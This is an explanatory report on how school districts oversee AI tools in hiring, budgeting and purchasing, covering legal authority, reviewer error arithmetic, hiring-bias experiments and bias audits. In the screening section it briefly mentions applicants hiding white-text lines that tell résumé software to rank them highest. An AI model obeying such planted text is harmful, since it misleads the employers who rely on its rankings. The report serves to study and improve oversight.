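# Human Oversight of AI in School District Hiring, Budgeting and Procurement

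## Who decides in a school district, and what human oversight of AI means

School districts are the local public bodies that run public schools in the United States. They hire staff, set budgets, and buy goods and services, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work. The software may score job applicants, forecast revenue, summarise a contract or draft a letter. Districts that use it commonly say that people still make the decisions. Human oversight means the arrangements that are supposed to ensure that people do.

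Most of the software provides decision support, meaning it gives a score, ranking, summary or recommendation to a person who then decides. An automated decision takes effect from the system's output without a person judging the individual case. A district can drift from decision support to automated decisions without changing its software. If staff invite every applicant above a cut-off score to interview and never open the files below it, the applicants below the cut-off have received an automated decision, whatever the district calls the tool. Whether people actually decide therefore depends on who has the power to decide and what that person looks at before using it.

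### The board, the superintendent and their offices

A school board, which voters elect in most districts, governs the district and employs a superintendent as its chief executive. Under the superintendent, a finance officer, often called the chief business official, forecasts revenue, assembles the budget and tracks spending. The human resources office advertises jobs, sorts applications and recommends whom to hire. The purchasing office writes specifications, collects bids and recommends a vendor. Small districts combine these jobs. *AI Is Changing Teacher Hiring. Here's How* (Sparks, 2026) describes a two-school Illinois district with no human resources department, where a principal and other administrators recruit and interview staff.

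State law commonly reserves certain acts to a vote of the board: adopting the budget, approving contracts, and appointing or dismissing staff. The details vary by state, and boards delegate a good deal. A typical division looks like this:

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who commonly approves it | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Finance officer and superintendent | Board | Forecasts of enrolment and revenue, draft tables |
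| Hiring | Human resources office and principals | Board or superintendent | Screening, ranking, interview questions |
| Dismissal | Supervisor and superintendent | Board | Evaluation scores, summaries of a personnel file |
| Purchase | Purchasing office | Board for large contracts, staff for small ones | Comparison of bids, contract summaries |

Two Texas statutes show how the law divides authority. Section 11.1511 of the state's Education Code, in FindLaw's January 2024 text, requires the board to adopt an annual budget, set a tax rate and monitor the district's finances. The board also decides whether to end or not renew the contracts of employees covered by Chapter 21, which deals with educators. It may enter into contracts or delegate that authority to the superintendent.

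Under Section 11.201, in the January 2026 text from FindLaw, the superintendent submits the proposed budget, initiates a dismissal or nonrenewal, and has authority over the assignment, supervision and evaluation of nearly all other staff. Neither section requires a board vote to hire an ordinary teacher, so the power to hire one depends on other provisions and on local policy. The Texas Education Code's *Preparation of Budget* directs the superintendent to "prepare, or cause to be prepared" the proposed budget, which allows the finance officer to prepare it and to use software in doing so.

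In Texas, the superintendent's staff write the proposal and the trustees vote on it. Staff use AI tools for hiring, budgeting and purchasing at the proposal stage. By the time the trustees vote, a forecast has already shaped the figures, and a screening score may have removed some applicants before the trustees could see their names.

### Rules, scores, text and agents

How hard a system is to review depends heavily on what it gives the reviewer. In their preprint book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people tend to conflate when they talk about what "the AI" did. District software falls roughly into the same four categories.

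A fixed rule applies conditions that someone wrote down, for example by setting aside any application without a teaching licence. Anyone who can read the rule can check the result. Disputes are about whether the rule is good and whether the data are correct.

Fairfax County Public Schools in Virginia used AI to help consolidate its employee records, its chief human resources officer, William Solomon, said on a panel reported by K-12 Dive. The district had more than 40,000 records scattered across different systems. It used AI to create a Python script that extracted the relevant information and organized it for upload to a single system. Although AI helped write it, a script of this sort is an ordinary program that a technician can read line by line and test on a sample of files. The script didn't pick anyone for a job or a pay rise, but a misfiled record could later affect somebody's seniority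 or pension, so even this kind of work deserves a spot check.

Predictive scores are harder to review. The software uses past data to estimate something, such as how many children will enrol next autumn or how well an applicant matches a post, and gives the reviewer a number. A principal who sees "72 out of 100" cannot tell from the number whether the applicant lost points for limited experience or because the software misread the file. To judge the score, the principal would need to know what it estimates, which records went into it and how often it has been wrong, and the vendor may hold much of that information.

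Generated text, by contrast, comes with fluent reasons that may be false. CASBO, California's association of school business officials, published an account of this by Grant Schimelpfening, an assistant superintendent in the Lindsay Unified district. He had uploaded the board's policies to ChatGPT to help answer questions about them. One answer impressed him enough that he used it in an email to a large group of employees. He had the policies and could easily have checked the answer against them first, but he did so only after sending the email. He found that some of the policies it cited did not exist, and had to retract the email.

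Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. A finance officer can look up a clause that a contract summary mentions, but can find a clause it left out only by reading the contract, in which case the summary has saved no time.

An agent carries out several steps itself. In a finance office, it might read incoming invoices, match them to purchase orders and queue the payments. Districts are only starting to use agents. The Illinois principal in Sparks's article built a hiring agent that analyses applications and helps prepare interviews. In *Can AI Take on the Grunt Work*, Jiang (2026) interviewed the superintendent of Sweet Home Central, near Buffalo, about plans for "digital coworkers" to take over paperwork in one department; finance is one of three under consideration. The district has already used the AI model Claude to build a bus-routing tool, which it expects to cut six hours of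 work on a single after-school run to minutes. A member of staff still enters the names and starts the run.

Reviewing an agent's finished work may come too late, because the email has already gone out or the payment has cleared. The useful controls are earlier limits on what the agent is permitted to do. Darapaneni and colleagues divide these permissions into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. For the invoice agent, they would determine which accounts it can read, what it may conclude about a vendor, which programs it can open and which transactions it can complete without a signature.

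One product can combine several of these. An applicant-tracking system might apply a licence rule, score the remaining applicants and write a paragraph about each. A reviewer who has checked the paragraph has still not checked the score.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight use three phrases to describe the human's role. A person in the loop must approve each case before it takes effect, like a human resources officer who reads every application before deciding on it. A person on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and intervenes when something looks wrong, like an accountant who watches software assign invoices to budget lines and stops unusual ones. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews totals, like a board member who helps set staffing priorities and reads a quarterly report.

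To oversee AI effectively, a person in the loop needs time. An officer who gives 400 applications three minutes each needs twenty hours. An officer with only two hours has eighteen seconds per application and will probably read the score and little else. A person on the loop needs an alert that arrives while the action can still be reversed. A person over the loop needs totals that would show a problem if there were one. A count of teachers hired, for example, will never show that the software ranked a good applicant too low.

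Joe Ayala, technology director of Santa Clara Unified in California, described to CASBO an arrangement in which people frame the task, AI drafts or summarises, and people review the result. This works for a letter, because the reviewer can read all of it. It works less well for selecting job candidates. K-12 Dive reported that an internal tool in Indianapolis scores the initial pool of applicants for principal posts, and a hiring committee then considers those who score high enough. However carefully the committee reviews these candidates, it may be unable to notice a mistake about an applicant it never saw. Even a reviewer who looks at everything may lean on the AI's recommendation, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

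### Answering for a decision without examining it

School boards often approve a whole list of hires in one vote. The trustees are then answerable for those appointments, and can face questions at the next meeting and lose their seats at the next election. Yet they have usually not examined any of the appointments, and may not have seen the applications, the ranking or the cut-off.

This practice long predates AI and is not scandalous. A board of seven part-time trustees cannot read a thousand files, so it relies on the superintendent, who relies on the human resources office, where somebody has read them. Screening software can remove that reader. If the office relies on a score instead, everyone in the chain is answerable for the list, but no one has examined how it was produced. The board's vote is good evidence of who holds authority but very weak evidence of human review, meaning examination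 by a person with both the authority and the information to change the output.

Under section 11.1511, a Texas board may require the chief business official, the curriculum director or someone in an equivalent position to appear in a closed session or testify at a public hearing, and the superintendent may not interfere. Trustees could use that power to ask how software produced a revenue forecast. The provision does not name the heads of human resources or purchasing. The same section requires the board to adopt a process through which employees, parents and members of the public can obtain a hearing on a complaint. Both provisions allow the district's use of software to be examined but do not require it.

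A board also cannot assume that its superintendent has tested the figures. *Superintendents Increasingly Report Economic Pressures on Their Districts* (Blad, 2026) describes a survey by AASA, the national superintendents' association, in which 54% of respondents said finance takes up most of their time. Only 17.8% listed fiscal management among their top three strengths.

### How common the tools are

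No federal data exist on how many districts use AI in hiring, so the best figures come from the EdWeek Research Center, the survey arm of the newspaper *Education Week*. In its nationally representative survey in autumn 2025 (reported by Sparks), 53% of 270 district recruiters used AI tools. In a related survey of more than 700 job-seekers, only 2% said they had applied in the past twelve months to a district that uses AI in hiring.

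The gap suggests that most applicants do not know, but it measures this only roughly. "Uses AI tools" could include a recruiter who drafts job advertisements with a chatbot but reads every application unaided. With 270 respondents, the 53% could also be off by about six points either way by chance, even in a simple random sample.

Estimates of the share of districts with an AI policy range from one in twenty to four in five. The low estimates come from the research organisation RAND. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a nationally representative sample of 231 districts, surveyed in autumn 2023. According to *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, a summary by the California School Boards Association, 5% of these districts had adopted AI-specific policies for students and 31% were developing one. In April 2026, Sparks reported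 in Education Week that a recent RAND study had put the figure at about one district in ten, and added that virtually none of the policies cover hiring. The one-in-ten figure comes from Education Week's report, as RAND's own summary, *Supporting Responsible AI Use in Schools*, describes gaps in district policy but does not include it.

At the high end, *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), from the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), found that 79% of districts had AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier. CoSN received 607 responses from education technology leaders between January and March.

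Much of the gap between these numbers arises because the surveys asked different questions. RAND's 5% counted formal policies for students and dates from two years before CoSN's 79%, which includes districts that added a passage on AI to an existing acceptable-use policy. Only 38% of districts in the CoSN survey had written a new policy specific to AI. The figures also depend on whether the guidance is for staff or students. In Washington, D.C., 45% of local education agencies had written guidance for staff use and 34% had it for student use, according to *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026) from OSSE, the city's education agency. State mandates will raise the counts. *Students Will Take the Lead on Crafting a Model AI Policy* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) counted at least five states that had started to require district policies.

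Even a high count would offer little reassurance about hiring, budgets and purchasing. CoSN's categories are acceptable use, academic integrity, data privacy and the adoption of instructional materials, and a district could cover all four without specifying who checks an applicant's score.

There is even less evidence on finance and purchasing. The newest survey is again from the EdWeek Research Center, which polled 262 district and school leaders between August and October 2026. *Nearly 1 in 3 District and School Leaders Skip AI for Operations* (Langreo, 2026) reported that nearly a third use no generative AI for operations. Among the rest, the five most common uses were communications, translation, strategic planning, employee evaluation and class scheduling. Budgeting, hiring and purchasing were not among them, although employee evaluation also involves consequential judgements about staff.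 Because the question was about generative AI, the survey may have missed older forecasting and scoring software.

CoSN's figure for AI in operations, 64% of districts, has limited relevance here because the question listed tools such as security cameras, student-safety monitoring and licence plate readers, with no item for finance or hiring. An earlier membership survey, CoSN's *Operational AI in Education* (2025), was meant to cover human resources and finance, but most of its questions were about computer networks. Only 12% of its 281 respondents reported clear direction and oversight of operational AI from district leaders, and 9% were actively managing its legal risks, in areas such as contracts and procurement.

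Demand for AI in district finance offices looks likely to grow. Blad (2026), in *Why Superintendents' Top Concerns Changed Fast in 2026*, reported a RAND survey of 481 district administrators in which 54% named budget shortages as a top concern, up from 33% in 2025. More than half of school finance leaders would like to use AI for budgeting and monitoring, according to Frontline Education (2026), which has an interest in the answer because it sells administrative software to districts. But one member of the international association of school business officials, who advises Massachusetts school boards on finance, posted a letter to its director, *going in the mail* (2026), calling the enthusiasm for AI in school finance contrary to the profession's values.

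None of these surveys measured whether AI changes which teacher gets the job, which programme loses its money or which vendor wins, or how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendations. Frontline came closest by comparing forecasts. Among districts that already use AI for forecasting, 57% described last year's forecast as very accurate, against fewer than 8% of the others. But the districts rated their own forecasts, and those that adopt forecasting tools may have had stronger finance offices to begin with. Frontline Education's *AI & Emerging Technology*, a companion page, reports from the same research that districts that use AI have higher chronic absenteeism and lower teacher retention. Frontline links that correlation to the strain that districts are already under, and the forecasting result needs the same caution about cause.

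## What a human reviewer adds to an AI recommendation

A district that says its staff make the final decision is claiming that they sometimes change the software's recommendations and are usually right when they do. The surveys of districts don't measure either. Simple arithmetic shows what the claim requires, and hiring experiments give an idea of how often reviewers meet that requirement.

### One review, step by step

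For example, a principal filling a maths post opens the applicant-tracking system and finds forty applicants ranked by score. She then reads every file knowing its score. A two-year gap in the work history of an applicant who scored 91 looks like time spent raising children, while the same gap for an applicant who scored 58 seems to explain the score. If she had read the files first, she would have had her own opinion to compare with the ranking.

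A reviewer with an hour to check 40 files can spend ninety seconds on each. That is enough time to confirm a teaching licence and the most recent job, but not to call a referee, who may be the only source that would contradict the AI's score. If the system screens out applicants below a cut-off score, the reviewer cannot assess them at all.

Disagreeing with the ranking also takes more effort and carries more risk than accepting it. Accepting takes one click, but to move an applicant from thirtieth place onto the interview list, a reviewer may have to write a justification and get a supervisor to sign it. If the new teacher does badly, colleagues will remember who overrode the software. In Houston, evaluators came under pressure to align their ratings of teachers with a value-added score, a statistical estimate of a teacher's effect on students' test-score growth. Such pressure leaves reviewers'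 formal authority intact but makes them less likely to override a recommendation, even when they would be right to.

### Error after review

Three numbers determine whether review reduces error. Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is then:

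e' = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − c) covers the errors the reviewer misses, and (1 − e)f covers the errors the reviewer introduces. The table compares two reviewers over 1,000 cases, assuming the system is wrong in 10% of them.

| Per 1,000 cases | No review | Attentive reviewer (c = 60%, f = 5%) | Near-passive reviewer (c = 10%, f = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors corrected | 0 | 60 | 10 |
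| System errors that remain | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Correct outputs reversed | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| Error after review | 10% | 8.5% | 9.9% |

The attentive reviewer catches well over half of the errors but lowers the error rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Correct outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so mistakenly reversing even a small share of them creates enough new errors to offset most of the corrections. The near-passive reviewer changes almost nothing.

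Review helps only if e·c exceeds (1 − e)·f. In a yes-or-no decision, this means that more than half of the reviewer's reversals have to be corrections. The attentive reviewer makes 105 reversals, of which 60 are corrections, and the other makes 19, of which 10 are corrections. A district can count overrides from its logs and see that one reviewer is more active, but it can't tell from the count whether either reviewer improves the decisions.

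The condition gets harder to meet as software improves. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, c has to be more than nine times f. If it is wrong 2% of the time, c has to be more than 49 times f. When the attentive reviewer checks the more accurate system, the error rate after review is 5.7%, nearly three times the 2% rate without review. A district that buys a more accurate product and keeps the same review procedure could end up with worse decisions than if it had followed the product's recommendations without review.

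The formula has two weaknesses. It counts every mistake as equally bad, though wrongly rejecting a good teacher and wrongly interviewing a weak one have quite different consequences. It also works only when someone can establish the right answer, as with a licence check or an invoice. When a district chooses between two experienced applicants, nobody knows at the time which would teach better, and the district will never see how the one it turned down would have done. In those cases a reviewer may still contribute things the formula leaves out, such as a reason the applicant can dispute, or knowledge of the school that was never in the data.

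### A biased tool and 528 reviewers

The largest experiment on what people do with a biased hiring tool is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), from the University of Washington. Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 US residents online and obtained usable data from 528 of them. Participants screened résumés for 16 occupations, none of them teaching jobs. Eight paid roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight paid $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and home health aide.

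In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people for interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers used work histories that other people had rated similar in quality, and signalled race through names and membership of student and community associations. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who passed the check had to favour one group, choosing two of its candidates and one from the other.

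Each participant did four rounds. The first had no AI recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, a simulated AI tool recommended one candidate from each group, leaned moderately towards one group, or recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate lean was realistic because the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and copied their preferences, which favoured White candidates between 61% and 84% of the time, depending on the job and the comparison group. They reversed the lean for half of the design, so some participants saw a tool that favoured non-White candidates.

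The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates than non-White ones.

| What the tool recommended | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate lean towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate lean towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
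| Non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with a balanced tool, people chose White and non-White candidates at rates that did not differ significantly. With a biased tool they moved a long way in whichever direction it leaned. Under the moderate lean, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the tool's own. Under the extreme version they resisted a little, going against the tool in about one round in ten for the high-paid jobs and one in seven for the low-paid ones. (Three of the sixteen comparisons between biased and unbiased conditions fell short of statistical significance, all of them involving the moderate lean.)

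Scepticism protected participants from biased recommendations only some of the time. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4% when an extremely biased tool followed common racial stereotypes, recommending White candidates for well-paid jobs and others for the rest. When such a tool went against the stereotypes, the figure was 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice the biases they have heard about and miss unfamiliar ones. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, though this comes from an exploratory analysis.

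Taking an implicit association test before screening seemed to help. This is a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical than those of participants who took it afterwards. The evidence is weak because the overall interaction was significant but no individual comparison was, and the trend is an average over all the rounds, including those without a biased tool. The test also reveals what the next task is about, since it asks people to sort faces and names by race.

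The participants had very little evidence that could have alerted them to the tool's bias, so these results do not show that they were inattentive. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the tool did not visibly worsen the choice. Each person saw the extreme tool only once. A fair tool that picked two of four equal candidates at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time, so a single such recommendation is no evidence of bias. The bias was visible only across hundreds of rounds, which only the researchers saw. A principal who fills three posts a year is in much the same position, but the human resources office sees every recommendation in the district and could notice a pattern that no individual principal could.

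There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the figures to a school district. The participants were not recruiters, had no stake in who got the job and would never meet the person they chose. The tool gave a yes or a no for each candidate, whereas many products give scores. All the candidates had men's names. Inattention was also common. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, which the researchers dropped from the analysis. A professional with more time and a colleague to answer to might do better, or might be more tired and do worse. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings policy article by members of the team, reports similar results from experiments on medical diagnosis and on judging emotions, which makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to their résumés. Districts would still learn more from an experiment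 with school recruiters and real applications.

### When reviewers reject bad advice

Older research is more mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even when they have evidence that it is better than their own judgement. In the formula, automation bias lowers c and algorithm aversion raises f. The paper also studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. For a time, the software displayed some scores wrongly. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

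*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) describes a set of Dutch experiments in which participants imagined deciding for a school board whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and told others that a human expert had. Most participants overrode the prediction, and they deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

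In their second study, they instead found selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no difference whether the advice came from a machine. The pattern did not appear in a third study, with civil servants. That study took place soon after a national scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to the danger.

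A district that tests only its software can miss bias that reviewers introduce through selective adherence. Suppose a system is wrong about 10% of applicants in each of two groups, and a reviewer wrongly reverses 2% of its correct outputs in both. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors about one group and 20% of those about the other, the error rates after review are 5.8% and 9.8%, although the software's error rates were equal. Combining human and AI judgment can also reduce bias. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) found that when people selected candidates from short biographies with help from several models, some models reduced the bias of the joint decision while others increased it.

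These experiments seem to conflict with the one from Washington, but I think the explanation is fairly simple.

The hotline staff and the Dutch participants had evidence that contradicted the score, while the Washington participants had four good résumés and nothing to suggest the tool was wrong. Reviewers can catch an error when they have independent information about the case, but even conscientious reviewers cannot catch one that shows up only in the totals across many cases.

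### Recruiters who feel in control

Evidence that contradicts an AI recommendation helps only if the reviewer looks at it. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. Nearly all said that they made the decisions themselves. However, one recruiter who filtered candidates with an internal tool said she did not need to double-check whom it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she saw herself as responsible and the bot as doing only what she told it to do.

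Much of AI's influence came before there was any recommendation to review. Recruiters had AI draft the job description, interview questions and scoring rubric, then summarise the interview. One recruiter gave the hiring manager both the summaries and the transcript, but said people very rarely went back to the transcript. A recruitment director said his team had used a rubric without checking it, and that its seventh item, which should never have been there, distorted the ranking of candidates. His staff had, in a sense, done their review, because they had assessed the candidates against the rubric. Surati and colleagues call AI in this role an "invisible architect".

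The longer-term worry is that reviewers will lose the ability to do the task unaided, which their c depends on. Several recruiters said they had lost the habit of reading résumés or were afraid they could not manage without ChatGPT. The problem seemed worst among junior staff. Other recruiters had learned new skills, such as writing spreadsheet formulas, and one said ChatGPT's shortlist had helped her overcome a prejudice against a candidate a colleague knew.

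Interviews cannot show how many of these unchecked outputs were wrong. The researchers approached 560 people, most of whom did not reply, and accepted only those who already used generative AI in hiring, in industries from biotechnology to publishing. The study is good evidence that a recruiter's feeling of control is a poor guide to how much checking goes on. If a superintendent asks the human resources office whether people make the decisions, staff will probably say yes and believe it, whether or not they check the AI's outputs.

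### Green's objection to oversight rules

If review is often this limited, requiring it may do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed some 40 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Because the policies assume that people can, he argued, they legitimise systems that an agency should never have adopted. A school board that would refuse to let software reject applicants may agree once it hears that a person will check each rejection. If that person has a c of 10%, the board has approved nearly the same arrangement it would have refused.

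The rule also shifts blame to the reviewer. When a bad decision comes to light, the vendor can say that its product only made a recommendation, and the district can blame the employee who approved it, even though that employee did not choose the product, set the cut-off or decide how many files to review in an hour. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025), where he teaches.

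He would instead put the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. School districts are better placed for this than most agencies because their elected boards already meet in public and vote on contracts.

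People can sometimes oversee algorithms. The hotline staff did so, at least in part, and so did most of the Dutch participants. Wilson and colleagues, whose results support Green about as strongly as any, still want to keep people in the process for their flexibility, accountability and moral capacity. But Green's argument doesn't depend on oversight always failing, only on agencies promising it without finding out whether theirs works. An oversight rule such as the one in the European Union's AI Act cannot by itself make a tired reviewer notice a mistake.

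### Measures that might raise the catch rate

The best-supported change is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people commit to an answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a district should expect complaints. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) takes a similar approach, adding small obstacles to the use of language models. Neither paper studied school hiring. The principal with forty files would also have to read them all without a ranking and lose most of the time the software was supposed to save. She could instead judge a random ten first and compare her order with the system's.

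Indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to write down their reasons. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. But many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees, which makes overriding a recommendation more work than accepting it. Asking for a sentence on a sample of acceptances as well would even this out. Surati and colleagues propose that recruiters explain their own reasoning before they see any automated content, which would combine both measures, though they have not tested it. Written reasons are useful only if reviewers write them themselves instead of having the software do it.

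Explanations from the system are a popular alternative, but the evidence on them is mixed. In some experiments that Wilson and colleagues review, explanations reduced overreliance, mainly on difficult tasks, while in others the effect depended on the type of explanation.

The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the Washington experiment, neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring protected participants, and the 13% shift after the association test was only a trend. The Dutch civil servants showed less selective adherence than the public, but the scandal may explain that. More encouragingly, in a 2024 experiment with German and Turkish candidates, which Wilson and colleagues describe, people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. That suggests training staff on the particular tool they use, with examples of its mistakes and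 its recommendations broken down by group, rather than giving them a general course on AI.

A second AI model may be a poor check on the first. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in twelve languages with paired statements on six workplace topics. All ten leaned the same way on every topic, including towards AI-assisted over human-only hiring. Agreeing with a statement is a different task from reading a résumé, but models that share a leaning may well share blind spots, and a checker with the same blind spots has a low c on the errors it most needs to catch.

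Seeded test cases let a district measure c and f directly. The human resources office adds some files to the queue that it knows the system scored wrongly and others that it knows the system scored correctly, then records how reviewers handle them. The unqualified candidate in the Washington experiment was a simple test case, but the tool never recommended that candidate, so it tested reviewers' attention more than their deference to the tool. The district should tell staff that test files exist and remove the files before they can take a real applicant's place.

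The test needs a fairly large number of files. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors and wrongly reverse 10 of 200 correct outputs. The estimates are c = 60% and f = 5%, the same as the attentive reviewer's, but f could plausibly be as high as 8%. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, an f of 8% would raise the error rate to 11.2% after review. So 250 test files would not be enough to show that this review helps, and a small district would have to pool its results with others or rely on its state association. The hiring experiments did not address whether seeding errors also keeps reviewers alert.

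Wilson and colleagues and Green both call for testing the human and the system together, which is feasible. *Better Together* (2025) reports two hiring experiments that compared whole procedures by their results. Groups of finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than groups chosen by screening résumés. This supports AI assistance, but it does not isolate what the human reviewers contributed, because the procedures used different sources of information. Passing a final interview is also weaker evidence of teaching ability than a year's performance in the classroom.

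A district could measure what reviewers add by taking a few hundred old applications whose facts it has since verified and processing them three ways: with staff alone, with the software alone, and with staff who see the software's output under their normal time limits. Districts usually skip the comparison between the software alone and staff with the software. If those two error rates are the same, the review hours would be better used to check the rubric, the cut-off and the applicants below it.

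## Screening applicants for school jobs

Many districts now use software to narrow the applicant pool before a committee meets anyone. In the EdWeek survey, 53% of recruiters used some kind of AI tool. An application passes through six stages between the job posting and the offer, and people can intervene in a different way at each one.

### From posting to offer

When a science teacher applies to a mid-sized district, her chances depend first on the posting, which someone in human resources writes or asks a chatbot to draft. Heubeck (2025) reports in *Will AI Be the Answer to K-12's Hiring Headaches?* that Dale Fisher, an assistant superintendent in Deerfield, Illinois, considers drafting postings a low-risk use of AI because staff control the text. Mistakes in a posting are easy to see, but they can affect every applicant because the scoring tool may compare each one with that text. If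 the posting asks for five years' experience that the job doesn't need, every newer teacher loses points, and someone reviewing a single file is unlikely to notice. The principal who will supervise the new teacher can prevent this by reading the posting and the rubric before anyone applies.

The software then parses her résumé, extracting the text and sorting it into fields such as employers, dates and licences. If it misses her chemistry licence, her record looks the same as that of someone who never had one. To catch such errors, staff can compare a few parsed records with the originals, or the district can let applicants check the fields. Parsing can also pick up text that a person would not see. Some applicants supposedly add a line in white type telling the software that they are the best candidate, though Fisher was not sure that anyone had done it.

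Scoring comes next. According to Sparks, two of the most commonly used products, PowerSchool's Applicant Tracking and HireVue, can match or rank candidates. A reviewer can read a candidate's file before looking at the score, then correct the score if it depends on a misread fact.

The district then applies a cut-off, which may be a fixed score or the number of interviews it has time for. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many applications go unread, usually without knowing whether a teacher who scores 70 differs from one who scores 69. Staff can lower the cut-off or read some of the applications below it.

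If the science teacher reaches an interview, the committee can learn things that the score left out, and software can help write the questions. In Golf School District 67, the two-school Illinois district whose principal built a hiring agent, few science applicants mentioned adapting lessons to different pupils. The agent drafted a question asking them to describe a unit they had adapted for English learners and students with disabilities.

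At the offer stage, Indianapolis Public Schools uses AI to help produce salary emails. Christina Aden Hamer, the district's human resources chief, told K-12 Dive that the tool calculates pay from the district's compensation rubrics and does not judge soft skills. A new employee can check the figure against the salary schedule and complain if it is wrong, but an applicant who fell below the cut-off has nothing comparable to check.

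### Indianapolis and Golf

Before Indianapolis built its screening tool for principals, a team of staff read every initial application and scored it on a rubric based on experience. The tool now applies the same rubric along with the department's priorities, and applicants with high enough scores go on to the hiring committee. The district spent a year asking its school community how comfortable it was with AI, then ran a pilot. It built its AI tools on Google's Gemini and does not allow staff to enter names or other personally identifiable information.

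Aden Hamer told the same panel that AI in the district "is not a replacement for any decision". That is a fair description of the final appointment, since the committee meets the candidates, but it is hard to reconcile with the initial screening. Staff used to decide one application at a time who would go forward. Now the score determines this unless someone reads the applications below the cutoff, and K-12 Dive's account doesn't mention anyone doing so. On that account, an applicant who scores too low is rejected by an automated decision, even though people wrote the rubric.

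The district could reply that the tool applies the rubric more consistently than a tired team would. That may be true, but even if the tool decides well, it is still deciding who advances. If Indianapolis kept the team's scores from earlier rounds, it could test how well the tool decides by running it on the same applications and having someone read every file on which the tool and the team disagree about who should advance.

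Golf's agent is also based on Gemini but is used differently. The principal, David Norman, uploads applications without identifying information, and the agent analyses each candidate's strengths, weaknesses and match with the posting. Administrators then decide whom to interview. The district has 600 students and a shrinking pool of candidates, so they can plausibly read every file, and a poor analysis need not rule anyone out. The main risk is that they read the agent's analysis first and it influences how they judge the candidate.

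Norman says the process has made him more objective. He used to decide at once to interview anyone who had attended his own college, and redaction has ended that habit. Education Week has since published *Ease the Teacher-Hiring Process with AI (Downloadable)* (Sparks and Tomko, 2026), which introduces guidance on adapting Golf's prompts for Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. A large district could copy the prompts in an afternoon, but it would find it harder to give administrators time to read all the applications. If it used the agent's analysis to discard most of them, its system would be much closer to Indianapolis's tool.

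### An impact ratio, worked through

Most bias audits of hiring software report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a district receives 200 applications from each of two groups, and the tool passes 60 people from the first group and 42 from the second. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.70.

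- The first group's selection rate is 60/200, or 30%.
- The second group's selection rate is 42/200, or 21%.
- The impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.70.

The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. This tool falls below 0.80, but six more passing applicants from the second group, for a total of 48, would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.99, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true ratio could easily be above the guideline. The ratio is even less reliable in a small district. If six of 20 applicants pass in the first group and four of 20 in the second, the ratio is 0.67, and one more pass in the second group raises it to 0.83.

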